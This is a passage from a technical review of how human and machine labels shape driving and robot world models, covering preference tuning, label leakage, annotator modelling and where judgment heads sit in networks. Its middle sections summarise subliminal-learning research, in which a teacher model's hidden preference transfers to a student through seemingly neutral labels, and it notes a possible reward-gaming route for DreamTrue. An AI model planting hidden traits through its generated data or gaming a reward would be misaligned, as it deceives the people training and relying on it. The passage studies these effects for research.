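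Many human judgments of simulated driving already exist. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents *WorldLens-26K*, a dataset of 26,808 scoring records for videos from driving world models, each with a short written reason for the score. Ten annotators in two groups scored the videos from 1 to 10 on realism, physical plausibility, consistency in space and time, and behavioral safety. They saw each video next to a depth map, a map of object types and the objects' 3D boxes, and took about two minutes per score. When the two groups disagreed, the video was evaluated again.

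The world models did badly, with average scores of about 2 to 3. Liang and colleagues trained a vision-language model on the records to score new videos automatically. They suggest the data could also supply rewards for tuning world models, but they don't report tuning one.

Developers who take up that suggestion should be careful with the safety score. Annotators were supposed to give low scores to abrupt or unsafe behavior, such as sudden collisions, and high scores to smooth and lawful behavior. This score is a sensible way to describe what happens in a video, but using it to reward a world model would teach the model to underestimate how often pedestrians step out from behind vans. The maze example has the same problem, because raters who are asked what is good do not necessarily judge what is likely.

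### World models tuned on human labels

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained *DreamTrue*, a world model for robot arms, on people's judgments of realism. They wanted to fix a mistake that comes from training mostly on successful demonstrations. When the gripper misses an object, a model trained this way may still predict that the object rises with the gripper.

Researchers altered recorded robot movements by shifting the hand's endpoint, so that some grasps would miss. No recording shows what would have happened next, but people can still spot an object that floats. Annotators labeled videos from DreamTrue and seven other world models for defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction, with one annotator per video. Researchers then trained a vision-language model to predict these labels, using 31,600 videos, including 3,680 real recordings that served as examples without defects.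 On new videos, the model matched the annotators' interaction labels 83 percent of the time.

Here the judgment model is separate from the world model, unlike in DLHF. For each planned movement, the world model generates several videos, the judgment model estimates the probability of each kind of defect, and training makes the videos with lower estimates more likely. For recorded movements, training also rewards videos for matching the recording pixel by pixel, with half the weight of each defect reward.

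Li and colleagues tested DreamTrue on 160 altered movements before and after this training. Three annotators who didn't know which model had made each video looked for defects, and their majority vote determined whether a video had one. The share of videos with an interaction defect fell from 48.1 percent (77 videos) to 6.3 percent (10 videos), and the share with an object defect fell from 31.9 to 3.1 percent. The reward was based on the video alone, without the planned movement, so DreamTrue could have increased its reward by showing the robot making an easier movement than the one requested. That doesn't seem to have happened, because the gripper followed the requested path about as closely as before.

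This is strong evidence that training on people's labels removes the defects people see, but weaker evidence that the predictions became true. If a robot grips a bottle near the top, the bottle might stay in its grip or slip, and a video of either outcome could be free of defects.

Li and colleagues also ran a test with known outcomes. Four robot policies made 240 attempts at tasks in a physics simulator, and DreamTrue predicted a video of each attempt from the robot's movements. Annotators watched the videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Of the 144 attempts that failed in the simulator, DreamTrue's videos showed a success in 12, compared with 26 for Ctrl-World, another robot world model. But Li and colleagues did not run this test on DreamTrue before it was trained on the human labels, so the improvement could come from the many other differences between the two models, such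 as DreamTrue's more accurate camera positions.

The clearest driving example uses human labels less directly. In *WAM-Sim0.1*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a driving world model with three rewards, for image quality, recognizable vehicles and pedestrians, and physical plausibility. The plausibility reward came from SoliReward, the judgment model that Lian and colleagues trained on pass/fail labels for generated videos. Adding it to the other two raised a separate plausibility score from 53.5 to 56.0, but a vision-language model gave that score, not people. Fifteen experts in autonomous driving also preferred WAM-Sim's videos to those of four competitors. But they compared whole systems, and WAM-Sim also has a new kind of memory, so we can't tell from their votes how much the human labels contributed.

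A driving simulator can also inherit preferences from its base model, as ReactDrive might from Cosmos3. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes how NVIDIA used VideoAlign to tune Cosmos-Predict2.5, a model from the same family as Cosmos3. VideoAlign is a model of viewers' preferences that scores a video's motion, visual quality and match with its text prompt. NVIDIA may have trained Cosmos3 differently.

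Some preference data in this field doesn't come from people. *ReWorld* (2026) tunes a robot video model on about 235,000 preference pairs generated with GPT-4o. A world model trained this way learns to match GPT-4o's judgments of what looks right, which may differ from a person's.

### When the wrong motion looks right

Errors in people's sense of motion could therefore become errors in the model's physics. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8 meters to stop from 40 km/h and about 31 meters from 80 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose, for illustration, that most raters expect doubling the speed to double the distance. They would prefer a simulated stop from 80 km/h that takes 16 meters to one that takes 31. DLHF would then lower the probability of the correct stop, and a planner that relied on the model would brake too late.

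The same mistake does less damage when it affects only a separate score. A critic trained by these raters might give a lower score to a car that brakes early, but the world model would still predict a 31-meter stop, and engineers could notice the conflict. After DLHF, the system may have no correct prediction left to compare with the raters' opinion, which is the problem described earlier as absorbed bias.

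DLHF has another problem that remains even if raters understand physics perfectly. If a share $q$ of raters prefers outcome $A$ to outcome $B$, the loss is smallest when

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The model's odds for the two outcomes end up equal to the odds with which people choose between them. In an earlier example, the woman stepped out 16 percent of the time and stayed at the kerb 84 percent. Raters may reasonably say that staying is more realistic, but their choice doesn't measure how often each outcome happens. If 95 percent of them choose staying, the model learns that she steps out only 5 percent of the time. Most of the puzzle games avoid this problem because each move has one correct result. Pass/fail labels also avoid it, as long as raters pass both outcomes.

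Bhamidipaty and colleagues would reply to the worry about physics by saying that they only need people to catch coarse violations, such as objects that pass through walls or vanish between frames. They point out that even infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, so adults should be able to judge these violations reliably. DreamTrue's labels target similar errors, and its results suggest that this kind of supervision works.

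I think this reply is right about the start of training, but it gets weaker as the model improves. Once the obvious errors are gone, a rater who must choose between two videos has to rely on subtle differences. DreamTrue didn't ask its annotators to choose between videos, but its training still compares the predicted defect probabilities within each group of videos. Even if all of them look fine, it can favor the one whose predicted probability is slightly lower. Developers could limit this by letting raters answer "can't tell" and by stopping training once most of them do.

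Developers can also keep recorded data in the training. If the recordings include hard stops from 80 km/h, each is evidence against the 16-meter stop. DreamTrue does this with its pixel reward, whereas RENEW tunes on preferences alone and uses the old recordings only as starting points. But recordings help less in unrecorded situations, which are mainly where developers want human judgments. DreamTrue uses only the defect rewards for altered movements, so the recordings can correct a shared human error there only if what the model learns from them generalizes to those movements.

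To find out how much this matters, researchers could repeat the RENEW experiments with two sets of labels for the same pairs, one from people and one from the program that has access to the true outcome. The pairs would need to include some that people might misjudge, such as braking distances or how far a struck object slides, and obvious ones such as walls. Researchers could then measure both trained models against the true outcomes. If the model trained on people's labels does as well as the other on walls but worse on braking, and its mistakes match the raters', it has learned what looks right to people.

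Li and colleagues could run an even simpler test on DreamTrue by repeating the same 240 simulated attempts with the version from before it was trained on human labels. If the labels taught the model when a grasp fails, the earlier version should produce many more than 12 false successes. If it produces about 12, the labels made the videos more believable without making them better at predicting whether the robot will succeed.

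## What labels reveal about the people and process that made them

Two raters watch the same video of a car passing a van near a woman at the kerb, and only one flags it as dangerous. The woman behaves identically in both viewings, so the difference between the labels comes from the raters. A network trained on those labels is also trained on that difference.

Label leakage is information in a label about the labeler or the labeling process, beyond the fact the label is meant to record. Let $S$ be the true state of the scene up to the moment being judged, $R$ everything about who made the label and how, and $Y$ the label itself. (In earlier formulas, $y$ was the fact.) The labels leak if

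$$I(Y; R \mid S) > 0.$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. The bar means we only compare labels for the same true state. The formula means that even among clips that show the same thing, the label carries information about who made it or how.

Suppose two raters each label half of a set of similar clips. The strict rater flags 90 percent of the clips they see, and the lenient rater flags 30 percent. If a clip is flagged, the odds are 3 to 1 that the strict rater labeled it. On average, one label provides about 0.3 bits of the 1 bit needed to tell the two raters apart, and a few dozen labels from the same person would identify the rater with near certainty.

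Disagreement alone doesn't show leakage. If both raters flagged 60 percent of these clips at random, they would often disagree, but nobody could tell from a flag which rater had made it. Lian and colleagues' annotators agreed on only 55 percent of their video comparisons, and their disagreement may have come from noise, personal habits or both.

### When it pays to model the labeler

A network usually receives an input $x$, such as the front-camera video, but not $R$. Training moves its prediction toward

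$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r),$$

which is the average of the raters' answers, weighted by how likely each rater is to have judged that clip.

If clips go to the two raters at random, nothing in the video indicates who rated it, and the best prediction for the pass is 0.6. Representing the two raters separately would not reduce the network's loss any further. The network instead learns their average strictness as if it were a fact about the street.

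If every rater misses pedestrians behind vans, as in the earlier example of absorbed bias, $R$ makes no difference to the label, so $I(Y; R \mid S)$ can be zero while the labels are wrong. The formula detects only differences between labelers or procedures that are present in the data.

Now suppose the strict rater works the night shift and rates all the night clips. Because the input now reveals the rater, the best predictions become 0.9 for night clips and 0.3 for day clips, and the average loss falls by the same 0.3 bits. The network may achieve this just by learning that passes at night are more dangerous, which is false and doesn't require representing the rater. Representing the rater helps more when one fact about her affects many predictions. If she also marks down hard braking, slow merging and close passes of parked cars, a network that infers who is rating can adjust all of these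 predictions at once.

A labeler model is useful only if the labels differ systematically between people or rules, and which person or rule applied can be inferred from the inputs.

### Recognizing annotators

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested for both conditions in three language datasets. Paid workers wrote the sentences or questions in these datasets, and a few workers wrote most of the two smaller ones. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model at the time, with and without the writer's identity attached to each example. They also compared its performance on examples by writers absent from training with its performance on a random test set of the same size. The last column of the table gives the range over five groups of five writers each.

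| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without identity (%) | Accuracy with identity (%) | Change on unseen writers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9 | 84.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2 | 56.4 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6 | 55.3 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

Knowing the writer helped on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance ($p = 0.12$). The researchers then removed the identities and trained BERT to recognize each dataset's five most productive writers from the text alone. An F1 score of 1 would mean the model found all of a writer's examples and attributed no others to that writer. The scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for MNLI.

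Geva and colleagues tested whether the large drops on OpenBookQA occurred because the unseen writers had written harder questions. They held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10 to 30 percent of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size fixed. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets and hardly changed in MNLI. The model had therefore needed to learn how that person wrote, and the questions were not especially hard.

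This is good evidence that a network can learn about the people behind its data, but these people had produced the input as well as the answer. A driving rater doesn't record the footage, and a score from 1 to 5 has no writing style that could identify the rater. Robot data can be more like the earlier case, because the recorded movements reflect the habits of the operator who demonstrates the task. If the same operator decides whether the attempt succeeded, a network could recognize the operator from the movements and predict how lenient the label will be. Waymo's raters also write down why they chose a particular frame, so a model trained on those notes could learn each rater's writing style.

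In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied labelers who judged existing text, which is closer to what driving raters do. They trained a model to predict each labeler's own answer from the text and two vectors. One was an annotator embedding, a learned vector that stands for the labeler, and the other summarized the labels that person had given to other examples. In one case, four people rated the sentiment of a sentence about age discrimination as −1, 0, −2 and −2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for all four, while the version with both vectors got three right.

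On this sentiment dataset, which had 1,481 labelers, the two vectors raised BERT's accuracy from 47.1 to 64.6 percent. On a dataset of offensive tweets, they raised it only from 75.1 to 75.8 percent. For labelers who were not in the training data, the vectors lowered accuracy from 43.9 to 37.9 percent on the sentiment data and by less than a point on four other datasets.

Adding the labeler's identity to the text, as Geva and colleagues had done, mostly made the predictions worse. This may be because many of these labelers had judged only a few dozen examples, which gave the model little data for learning about each labeler.

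People's labeling habits are thus stable enough for a model to learn when it is given the labelers' identities. But Deng and colleagues supplied those identities, so their result doesn't show that a model can infer them. A driving network would have to infer them from the recording. The city could be a clue, for example, if a different office rates the clips from each city.

### Instructions and the choice of what to label

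Written instructions can affect labels as much as personal habits do. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether models warn of danger in time, and its annotators mark the frame in which a risk begins. When the start is ambiguous, they choose a later frame, because an early mark would penalize reasonable warnings. That makes sense for a test, but a model trained on these marks would learn that danger starts late.

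For *CausalAgents* (2022), five people labeled each scene in a Waymo dataset, marking every road user that affected the car's driving. Their instructions told them to include a road user if they were unsure, and the researchers counted anyone whom at least one of the five had marked. Suppose each labeler wrongly marks a harmless cyclist 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The cyclist then counts as relevant with probability

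$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

whereas a majority vote would include the cyclist less than 1 percent of the time. The researchers accepted such errors to avoid missing anyone important. If each labeler overlooks an important pedestrian 30 percent of the time, a majority vote drops her in 16 percent of cases and the rule they used in only 0.2 percent.

If everyone works under the same instructions for the whole project, a network can learn how the instructions affect the labels without representing the instructions themselves. But if the company switches in November from "when unsure, mark later" to "when unsure, mark earlier", bare trees in the video become a clue to which rule the annotator followed.

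Choosing what to label also adds information. Waymo's labelers pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, which Xu and colleagues say avoids a bias from the car's earlier motion. The driving model receives the past four seconds of the car's motion as input, so in a braking scene that input may include the first moments of braking. On the road, the model has to start braking before its input shows any.

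The ratings reflect the forecasting network that proposed the paths as well as the raters' taste, because raters can't give a high score to a path the network didn't propose.

### Raters who know what happened next

Waymo's labelers know how each recording ends when they choose the frame and rate the paths, while the driving model gets only images and motion up to that frame.

Hindsight does less harm to numerical ratings than one might expect. In an earlier example, the woman at the kerb stepped out 16 percent of the time. Suppose a rater who knows the outcome gives "hold speed" a 5 if she stepped out and a 9 if she stayed. Neither score is fair to a car that couldn't know which would happen, but a model trained to predict the average score learns

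$$0.16 \times 5 + 0.84 \times 9 \approx 8.4,$$

which is a fair grade for taking that risk.

This works only if the rated clips are representative. Suppose a search for unusual events keeps every clip in which she stepped out and one in ten of those in which she stayed. She then steps out in 66 percent of the rated clips, and the average score for holding speed drops to 6.4. A model trained on these ratings would be too cautious at ordinary crossings. Waymo's search also favors rare events, so developers would have to correct for that to train a general driving score on the ratings. In this example, they could give each clip in which she stayed ten times the weight.

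Written explanations are harder to correct because different reasons can't be averaged. A labeler who has watched the woman step out may write that the car slowed because she was crossing, even though she was still on the kerb when it began to slow. A model trained on such explanations learns to give reasons it has no evidence for. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model that writes out its reasoning, reports this problem in existing datasets and attributes it to showing labelers the whole video. For its own dataset, labelers split each recording at the moment of decision and cite only causes visible before the split.

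Automatic labelers can have the same advantage. In *WorkDrive* (2026), a language model explains driving decisions near roadworks using two frames from before the decision, one from the moment of the decision, and three from after it, with the car's future path drawn in. The driving model that trains on these explanations receives neither the later frames nor the future path, which *WorkDrive* says prevents the path from leaking into its predictions. This does prevent the driving model from reading the path directly, but the explanations can still depend on the path because the labeling model had it when producing them.

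### Labels written by models

*Reason or Recite* (Kulkarni, 2026) measured this kind of leakage in 44,040 machine-made labels for footage from fixed traffic cameras. Google's Gemini had described each video, and Gemma had turned the descriptions into questions, answers and reasoning. In scene-description tasks, 10.1 percent of the reasoning contained phrases such as "the provided description", which refer to text that a model trained on the labels will never receive. The share across all tasks was about 1 percent. Both figures are lower bounds because the search only caught explicit wording. One video also had a set of questions about a collision that never happened, apparently because they were all generated from the same mistaken description.

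The test scored open-ended answers by their similarity to a reference answer, so it rewarded imitating the labeler. In one example, the reference described only one of three vehicles, and an answer that did the same scored higher than an accurate answer that covered all three. On questions that required checking whether something had happened, false verdicts scored 0.57 on average and true ones 0.61. Kulkarni won the competition by training one model on the answers alone to learn their style and another to reason from evidence, then having a third model choose between their answers. But because the training labels came from one pipeline, the first model could learn that pipeline's style without telling labelers apart.

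A label can also carry a trait of the model that produced it, even if nobody can see that trait in the label. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers. Then they train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists and ask it to name its favorite animal.

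In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 87 percent of the time when they trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on to the network, and 3 percent of the time when they trained all of the network's weights. Nief and colleagues had found the strongest effect with medium-sized adapters and concluded that such adapters cause it. But Feng and colleagues found that smaller adapters transfer the preference better when the learning rate suits their size, and that training all the weights can also transfer it, given far more data.

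The effect is fragile in other ways. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when its opening instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9 percent when it had no opening instructions.

Cloud and colleagues held that the teacher and student must share a base model. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, set out the reasoning. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the direction in which the preference moved them and $\varepsilon$ is how far. If training moves the student by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

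$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top\Delta.$$

This is negative if $\delta$ is small and points even partly in the direction of $\Delta$. Imitating the teacher's numbers can move the student in such a direction, and the student then takes on some of the preference. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee.

The evidence mostly supports the condition, since transfer between different models is possible but usually very weak. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before training. The reverse pairing also showed no clear transfer. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small language models. When teacher and student were copies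 of the same model, 97 percent of the students showed a stronger preference than any student in a control group, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19 percent exceeded the controls, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

Hatami and colleagues' experiment is the closest to automatic image labeling. They trained a vision-language model, the teacher, to prefer pictures of one animal, then had it label images of colored shapes. Each label had to be eight numbers within a range set by the number of shapes. For four shapes, any numbers from 25 to 49 were correct. A student from the same base model then trained on 8,000 of these labeled images. When the teacher preferred pandas, the student chose the panda from six animal pictures 40.4 percent of the time, compared with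 30.5 percent for a student of an unbiased teacher. This 9.9-point difference was the largest effect, and sampling the teacher's numbers in a different way, with the same model and animal, reduced it to 1.6 points.

Hatami and colleagues chose a task with many correct answers so that the preference could affect the label. If the true state allows only one label, and the labeler always gives it, then $I(Y; R \mid S) = 0$ and the label carries no information beyond the state. A correct yes-or-no answer about whether a car hit someone therefore can't reflect a hidden preference, but a written explanation easily can. A teacher's full list of probabilities can also contain more information than its top answer. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that students trained on a teacher's probabilities for some of its memorized facts also learned something about the facts left out.

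The student seems to pick up the teacher's topic more than its attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named the cat in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. Training on numbers also shifted the students' internal representations of unrelated images toward the teacher's topic. These experiments show a change in the student itself but give no evidence that it represents the teacher as a separate agent with preferences, so the effect is closer to absorbed bias than to a judgment model.

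Real labeling pipelines can meet the shared-base condition. Kulkarni had Qwen 3.5 9B rewrite the reasoning for all the traffic labels, then trained an adapter for the same model on the result. Nobody had given the rewriting model a hidden preference, so there may have been nothing to pass on. The risk is greater if developers first tune the labeling model for some other purpose.

### Using labelers' errors to recover the facts

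Modeling labelers can also be useful. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates how often each labeler makes each kind of mistake, then uses those estimates to work out the probable true label for each item.

Suppose Ana and Ben each check 1,000 clips for a pedestrian behind a van, and 200 of the clips contain one. Ana is cautious and flags 90 percent of the clips with a pedestrian, but also 20 percent of the clips without one. Ben flags only 60 percent of the clips with a pedestrian and 1 percent of the rest. If they make their mistakes independently, the expected results are as follows.

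| Ana | Ben | Clips | Clips with a pedestrian | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 110 | 108 | 99% |
| flags | doesn't flag | 230 | 72 | 31% |
| doesn't flag | flags | 18 | 12 | 65% |
| doesn't flag | doesn't flag | 642 | 8 | 1% |

A flag from Ben alone is stronger evidence than a flag from Ana alone, because Ben rarely flags an empty street. Averaging their labels would lose this difference, since it would give 50 percent whenever they disagree.

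In practice, developers don't know the fourth column or the error rates. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess about each clip, such as the share of labelers who flagged it. It uses these guesses to estimate each labeler's error rates, then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability for each clip. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Two labelers are too few for this to work without other information. If Ana were always right, 340 of the clips would contain a pedestrian. Ben would then have flagged 32 percent of those and 3 percent of the rest, and the first three columns of the table would be the same. Developers need a third labeler who makes mistakes independently, or some clips whose true contents are known from sensor data.

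The method can correct for Ana's caution because Ben doesn't share it. But if the van hides a woman completely from the front camera, neither of them flags her, and the method gives her a probability of 1 percent. More labelers watching the same video would lower that probability further. The method also works only when a label has a factual answer, so it can't establish whether a car was "too cautious". For labels like that, it makes more sense to predict each person's opinion, as Deng and colleagues do.

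To use either method, developers have to record who made each label, but they don't need to give those names to the driving network. If the network trains on the corrected probabilities, individual labelers' habits affect its training data less, so modeling those habits improves its predictions less.

### Tests for driving and robot labels

The evidence that networks recognize individual labelers comes from text. Kulkarni found traces of a labeling pipeline in traffic data, and Hatami and colleagues transferred a preference through labels for artificial images. Neither result shows whether a driving or robot network can identify who labeled a clip, whether it would predict labels better if given that information, or how much accuracy it would lose on new labelers. The effect of hindsight on Waymo's ratings is also unknown. Measuring it would require a second set of ratings from people who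 see only what the car had sensed at the time.

Geva and colleagues' experiments would carry over to driving with few changes. Researchers could train a score head on clips from all but one rater, test it on that rater's clips, and compare the result with that from a random test set of the same size. If accuracy falls, they could add a tenth of the rater's clips to the training data. A quick recovery would show that accuracy fell because the head hadn't learned the rater's habits, not just because the clips were hard to score. To test whether the video reveals the rater, they could train a second network to identify the rater from the video alone. If it did no better than chance, tracking individual raters would not help the driving network.

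Researchers could test for the labeling rules instead of the person by swapping the instructions. Two groups would mark when danger begins in the same clips, one told to mark later when unsure and the other earlier. Researchers would train a network on both sets of labels, with a small symbol in the corner of the video showing which rule applied. They would then show it new clips twice, changing only the symbol. If the predicted start of danger moved with the symbol, the network would be predicting what annotators mark under each rule, because the street is the same in both versions. Without the symbol during training, the network could only learn a compromise between the two rules, and its output would not show that there had been two.

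## Where the prediction of judgments sits in the network

A driving system that trains on ratings contains a model that predicts the raters' judgments. Where that model sits in the network determines whether the raters' opinions affect only the system's predicted scores or also its predictions of what will happen on the street.

The way to find out is to follow the gradient. For each loss, training computes a gradient, which gives the change to every parameter that would lower the loss fastest. Let $\theta$ be the parameters that predict the scene and $\phi$ the parameters of the head that predicts a score. The total loss is

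$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{scene}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{judgment}}(\theta, \phi).$$

The judgment model is part of the world model if the judgment loss can change $\theta$, and sits beside it if the loss can change only $\phi$. Engineers choose between these with a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant during training so that no gradient passes through it.

Suppose low sun sometimes washes out the kerb in the front-camera video. When it does, the car's lidar, a laser scanner, still detects the woman, but a rater who watches only the video can't see her. The rater scores the car's approach from a clip that ends before anyone steps out. There are four possible situations, shown here with invented numbers.

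| Situation | Chance that someone steps out | Average score for holding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Woman at the kerb, clear video | 16% | 5 |
| Woman at the kerb, glare | 16% | 9 |
| Empty kerb, clear video | 0% | 9 |
| Empty kerb, glare | 0% | 9 |

A latent state has to distinguish two situations only if the model is trained to make different predictions in them. The information it must contain therefore depends on which losses train it.

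### A head on a frozen world model

The failure classifier in Sirius-Fleet, the household robot system described earlier, is a head of this kind.

In the example, a frozen world model that predicts only road users' motion has to distinguish a woman at the kerb from an empty kerb, but it can discard the glare. A score head that reads its latent state then can't tell whether the rater saw her. If a quarter of the clips with a woman have glare, the head learns to predict

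$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 9 = 6$$

for all of them. A world model that predicts camera images would keep the glare because it has to draw it, and the head could then learn both scores. So freezing protects the scene predictions from the raters' mistakes, but it doesn't stop the head from learning what raters fail to see.

A separate head for predicting the raters' judgments is also easy to replace. If the company writes new scoring instructions, it can train a new head without changing how the network predicts pedestrians.

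### A separate reward model for imagined futures

A judgment model can also be a separate network that scores the futures a world model generates. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, ReQueST, which was designed to learn what a user wants without first letting the system do anything dangerous.

ReQueST first trains a world model on recordings of random behavior, with no user involved. It then generates imagined sequences of events and asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several classifiers learn to predict the label, and the reward for a step is

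$$\hat R = \sum_{c} p(c)\, R_c,$$

where $p(c)$ is the average probability that the classifiers give to label $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed number of points for that label. Once the classifiers are good enough, a planner uses the world model to look ahead and picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

The system chooses the imagined sequences for what their labels would teach it. Some are sequences on which the classifiers disagree. Others have the highest predicted reward, so the user can catch behavior that the classifiers wrongly consider good. The rest have the lowest predicted reward or differ most from anything the user has already labeled. To find them, ReQueST maximizes

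$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures one of these four qualities for the sequence $\tau$, $p(\tau)$ is the world model's probability for it, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. This search does send gradients through the world model, but they change the imagined sequence and leave the world model's parameters as they were. The user's labels train only the classifiers.

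In a simple navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a square and then started in the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize the trap from imagined visits and never entered it. Agents whose training labels came only from real movements failed 75 percent of the time. The best $\lambda$ depended on the task. Navigation required imagined positions that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting corner, while in a car-racing game the method worked best when every sequence was possible under the world model. All the users were programs with access to the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make mistakes.

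At the crossing, a separate reward model could learn the effect of glare directly from the rated videos. But during planning, it scores the images the world model generates. If those images leave out the glare, the reward model will predict a 5 where real raters would give a 9.

A separate network does not by itself keep judgments out of the world model. DreamTrue, the robot world model from the section on realism, had a separate judgment model, but developers used its defect estimates to train the world model. In Physical Intelligence's $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the value function is also a second network, and developers add its estimates as text labels to the data that trains the robot's policy.

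Learned reward models that stand alone can also generalize poorly to new kinds of tasks. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on text versions of tasks such as household chores and online shopping, and the prediction error more than doubled on kinds of tasks missing from the training data. Their alternative replaces the trained reward model with a language model that lists the objects in the current situation and their attributes, then makes a similar list for the goal. The reward is the similarity between the two lists. This suits a goal like "the mug is on the table", but it's hard to see what list would describe driving that isn't too cautious.

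### Rewards that shape the latent state

Dreamer trains its reward head and its world model together. The three prediction terms given at the start of this reference, for the image, the reward and the continue flag, are only part of its loss. Let $q_t$ be the encoder's distribution over latent states after it receives the image at time $t$, and $p_t$ the distribution that the world model predicted beforehand. The full loss that Hafner and colleagues use is

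$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \max\!\big(1, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t)\big) + 0.1\,\max\!\big(1, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t))\big),$$

summed over time, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. The first of the two added terms trains the world model to predict the encoder's states. The other pulls the encoder, more gently, toward states that are easy to predict. Each term stops having an effect once the difference falls below 1, so the encoder isn't under constant pressure to throw away information for the sake of predictability.

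The reward and continue terms in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ have no stop-gradient, so their gradients train the latent state. If the reward is a human score, the latent state in the glare example must encode the woman to predict motion and the glare to predict the score. It has to distinguish a visible woman, a hidden woman and an empty kerb. If takeovers end episodes, the continue term also trains the latent state to contain whatever helps predict when the safety driver will step in.

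Hafner and colleagues tested how strongly rewards affect Dreamer's latent state by blocking either the gradients from rewards and values or the gradients from image reconstruction on 14 tasks. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This makes sense, because a state detailed enough to reconstruct the image already contains most of what a reward head needs. But they measured Dreamer's task performance, not the contents of its latent state, and their rewards did not come from raters. Reward gradients could have little effect on performance and still change predictions in the few situations where raters and facts disagree.

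Some newer world models do not use reconstruction. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a version of Dreamer that predicts the next frame's internal representation instead of its pixels. Because such a model doesn't have to redraw the glare, training puts less pressure on it to keep the glare in its latent state, and a human score could affect that state more.

Dreamer 4 only partly separates reward prediction from video prediction. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap built it to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft after training only on recordings (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). Its world model is a transformer, a network that processes a list of vectors called tokens, each of which can read information from others. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict video. Developers then add "agent tokens", which the reward head and the policy use as input. The agent tokens can read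 all the other tokens, but the others can't read them. This is meant to keep the current task from influencing the predicted video except through the actions.

So predicted rewards cannot affect the video prediction while the model runs. But during this stage of training, the reward loss changes the shared weights that process the video. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which reproduces Dreamer 4, describes gradients from the reward passing back into the dynamics. If the rewards were human scores, raters' mistakes could change the predicted street even though the street tokens never attend to a score. Dreamer 4 keeps training on video at the same time, which limits this effect. The developers freeze the transformer only in the last stage, when the policy trains in imagined games.

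MuZero goes furthest. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it with the loss

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + \ell^{v}(G_{t+k}, v^k_t) + \ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k}, p^k_t)\Big] + c\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

From the situation at time $t$, the model looks $K$ actions ahead. At each step $k$ it predicts the reward $r^k_t$, the value $v^k_t$ (the total reward still to come) and the policy $p^k_t$ (the probability of each next move). The loss compares these with the reward $u$ that actually followed, an estimate $G$ of the later rewards, and the policy $\pi$ produced by a search through possible futures. The last term keeps the parameters small. The loss has no term for the image, and nothing requires the latent state to match the true state of the game.

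*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) points out that the values and recommended moves also derive from the rewards. In one simple control task, high-value and low-value situations were often physically close, but MuZero's latent space was organized by value.

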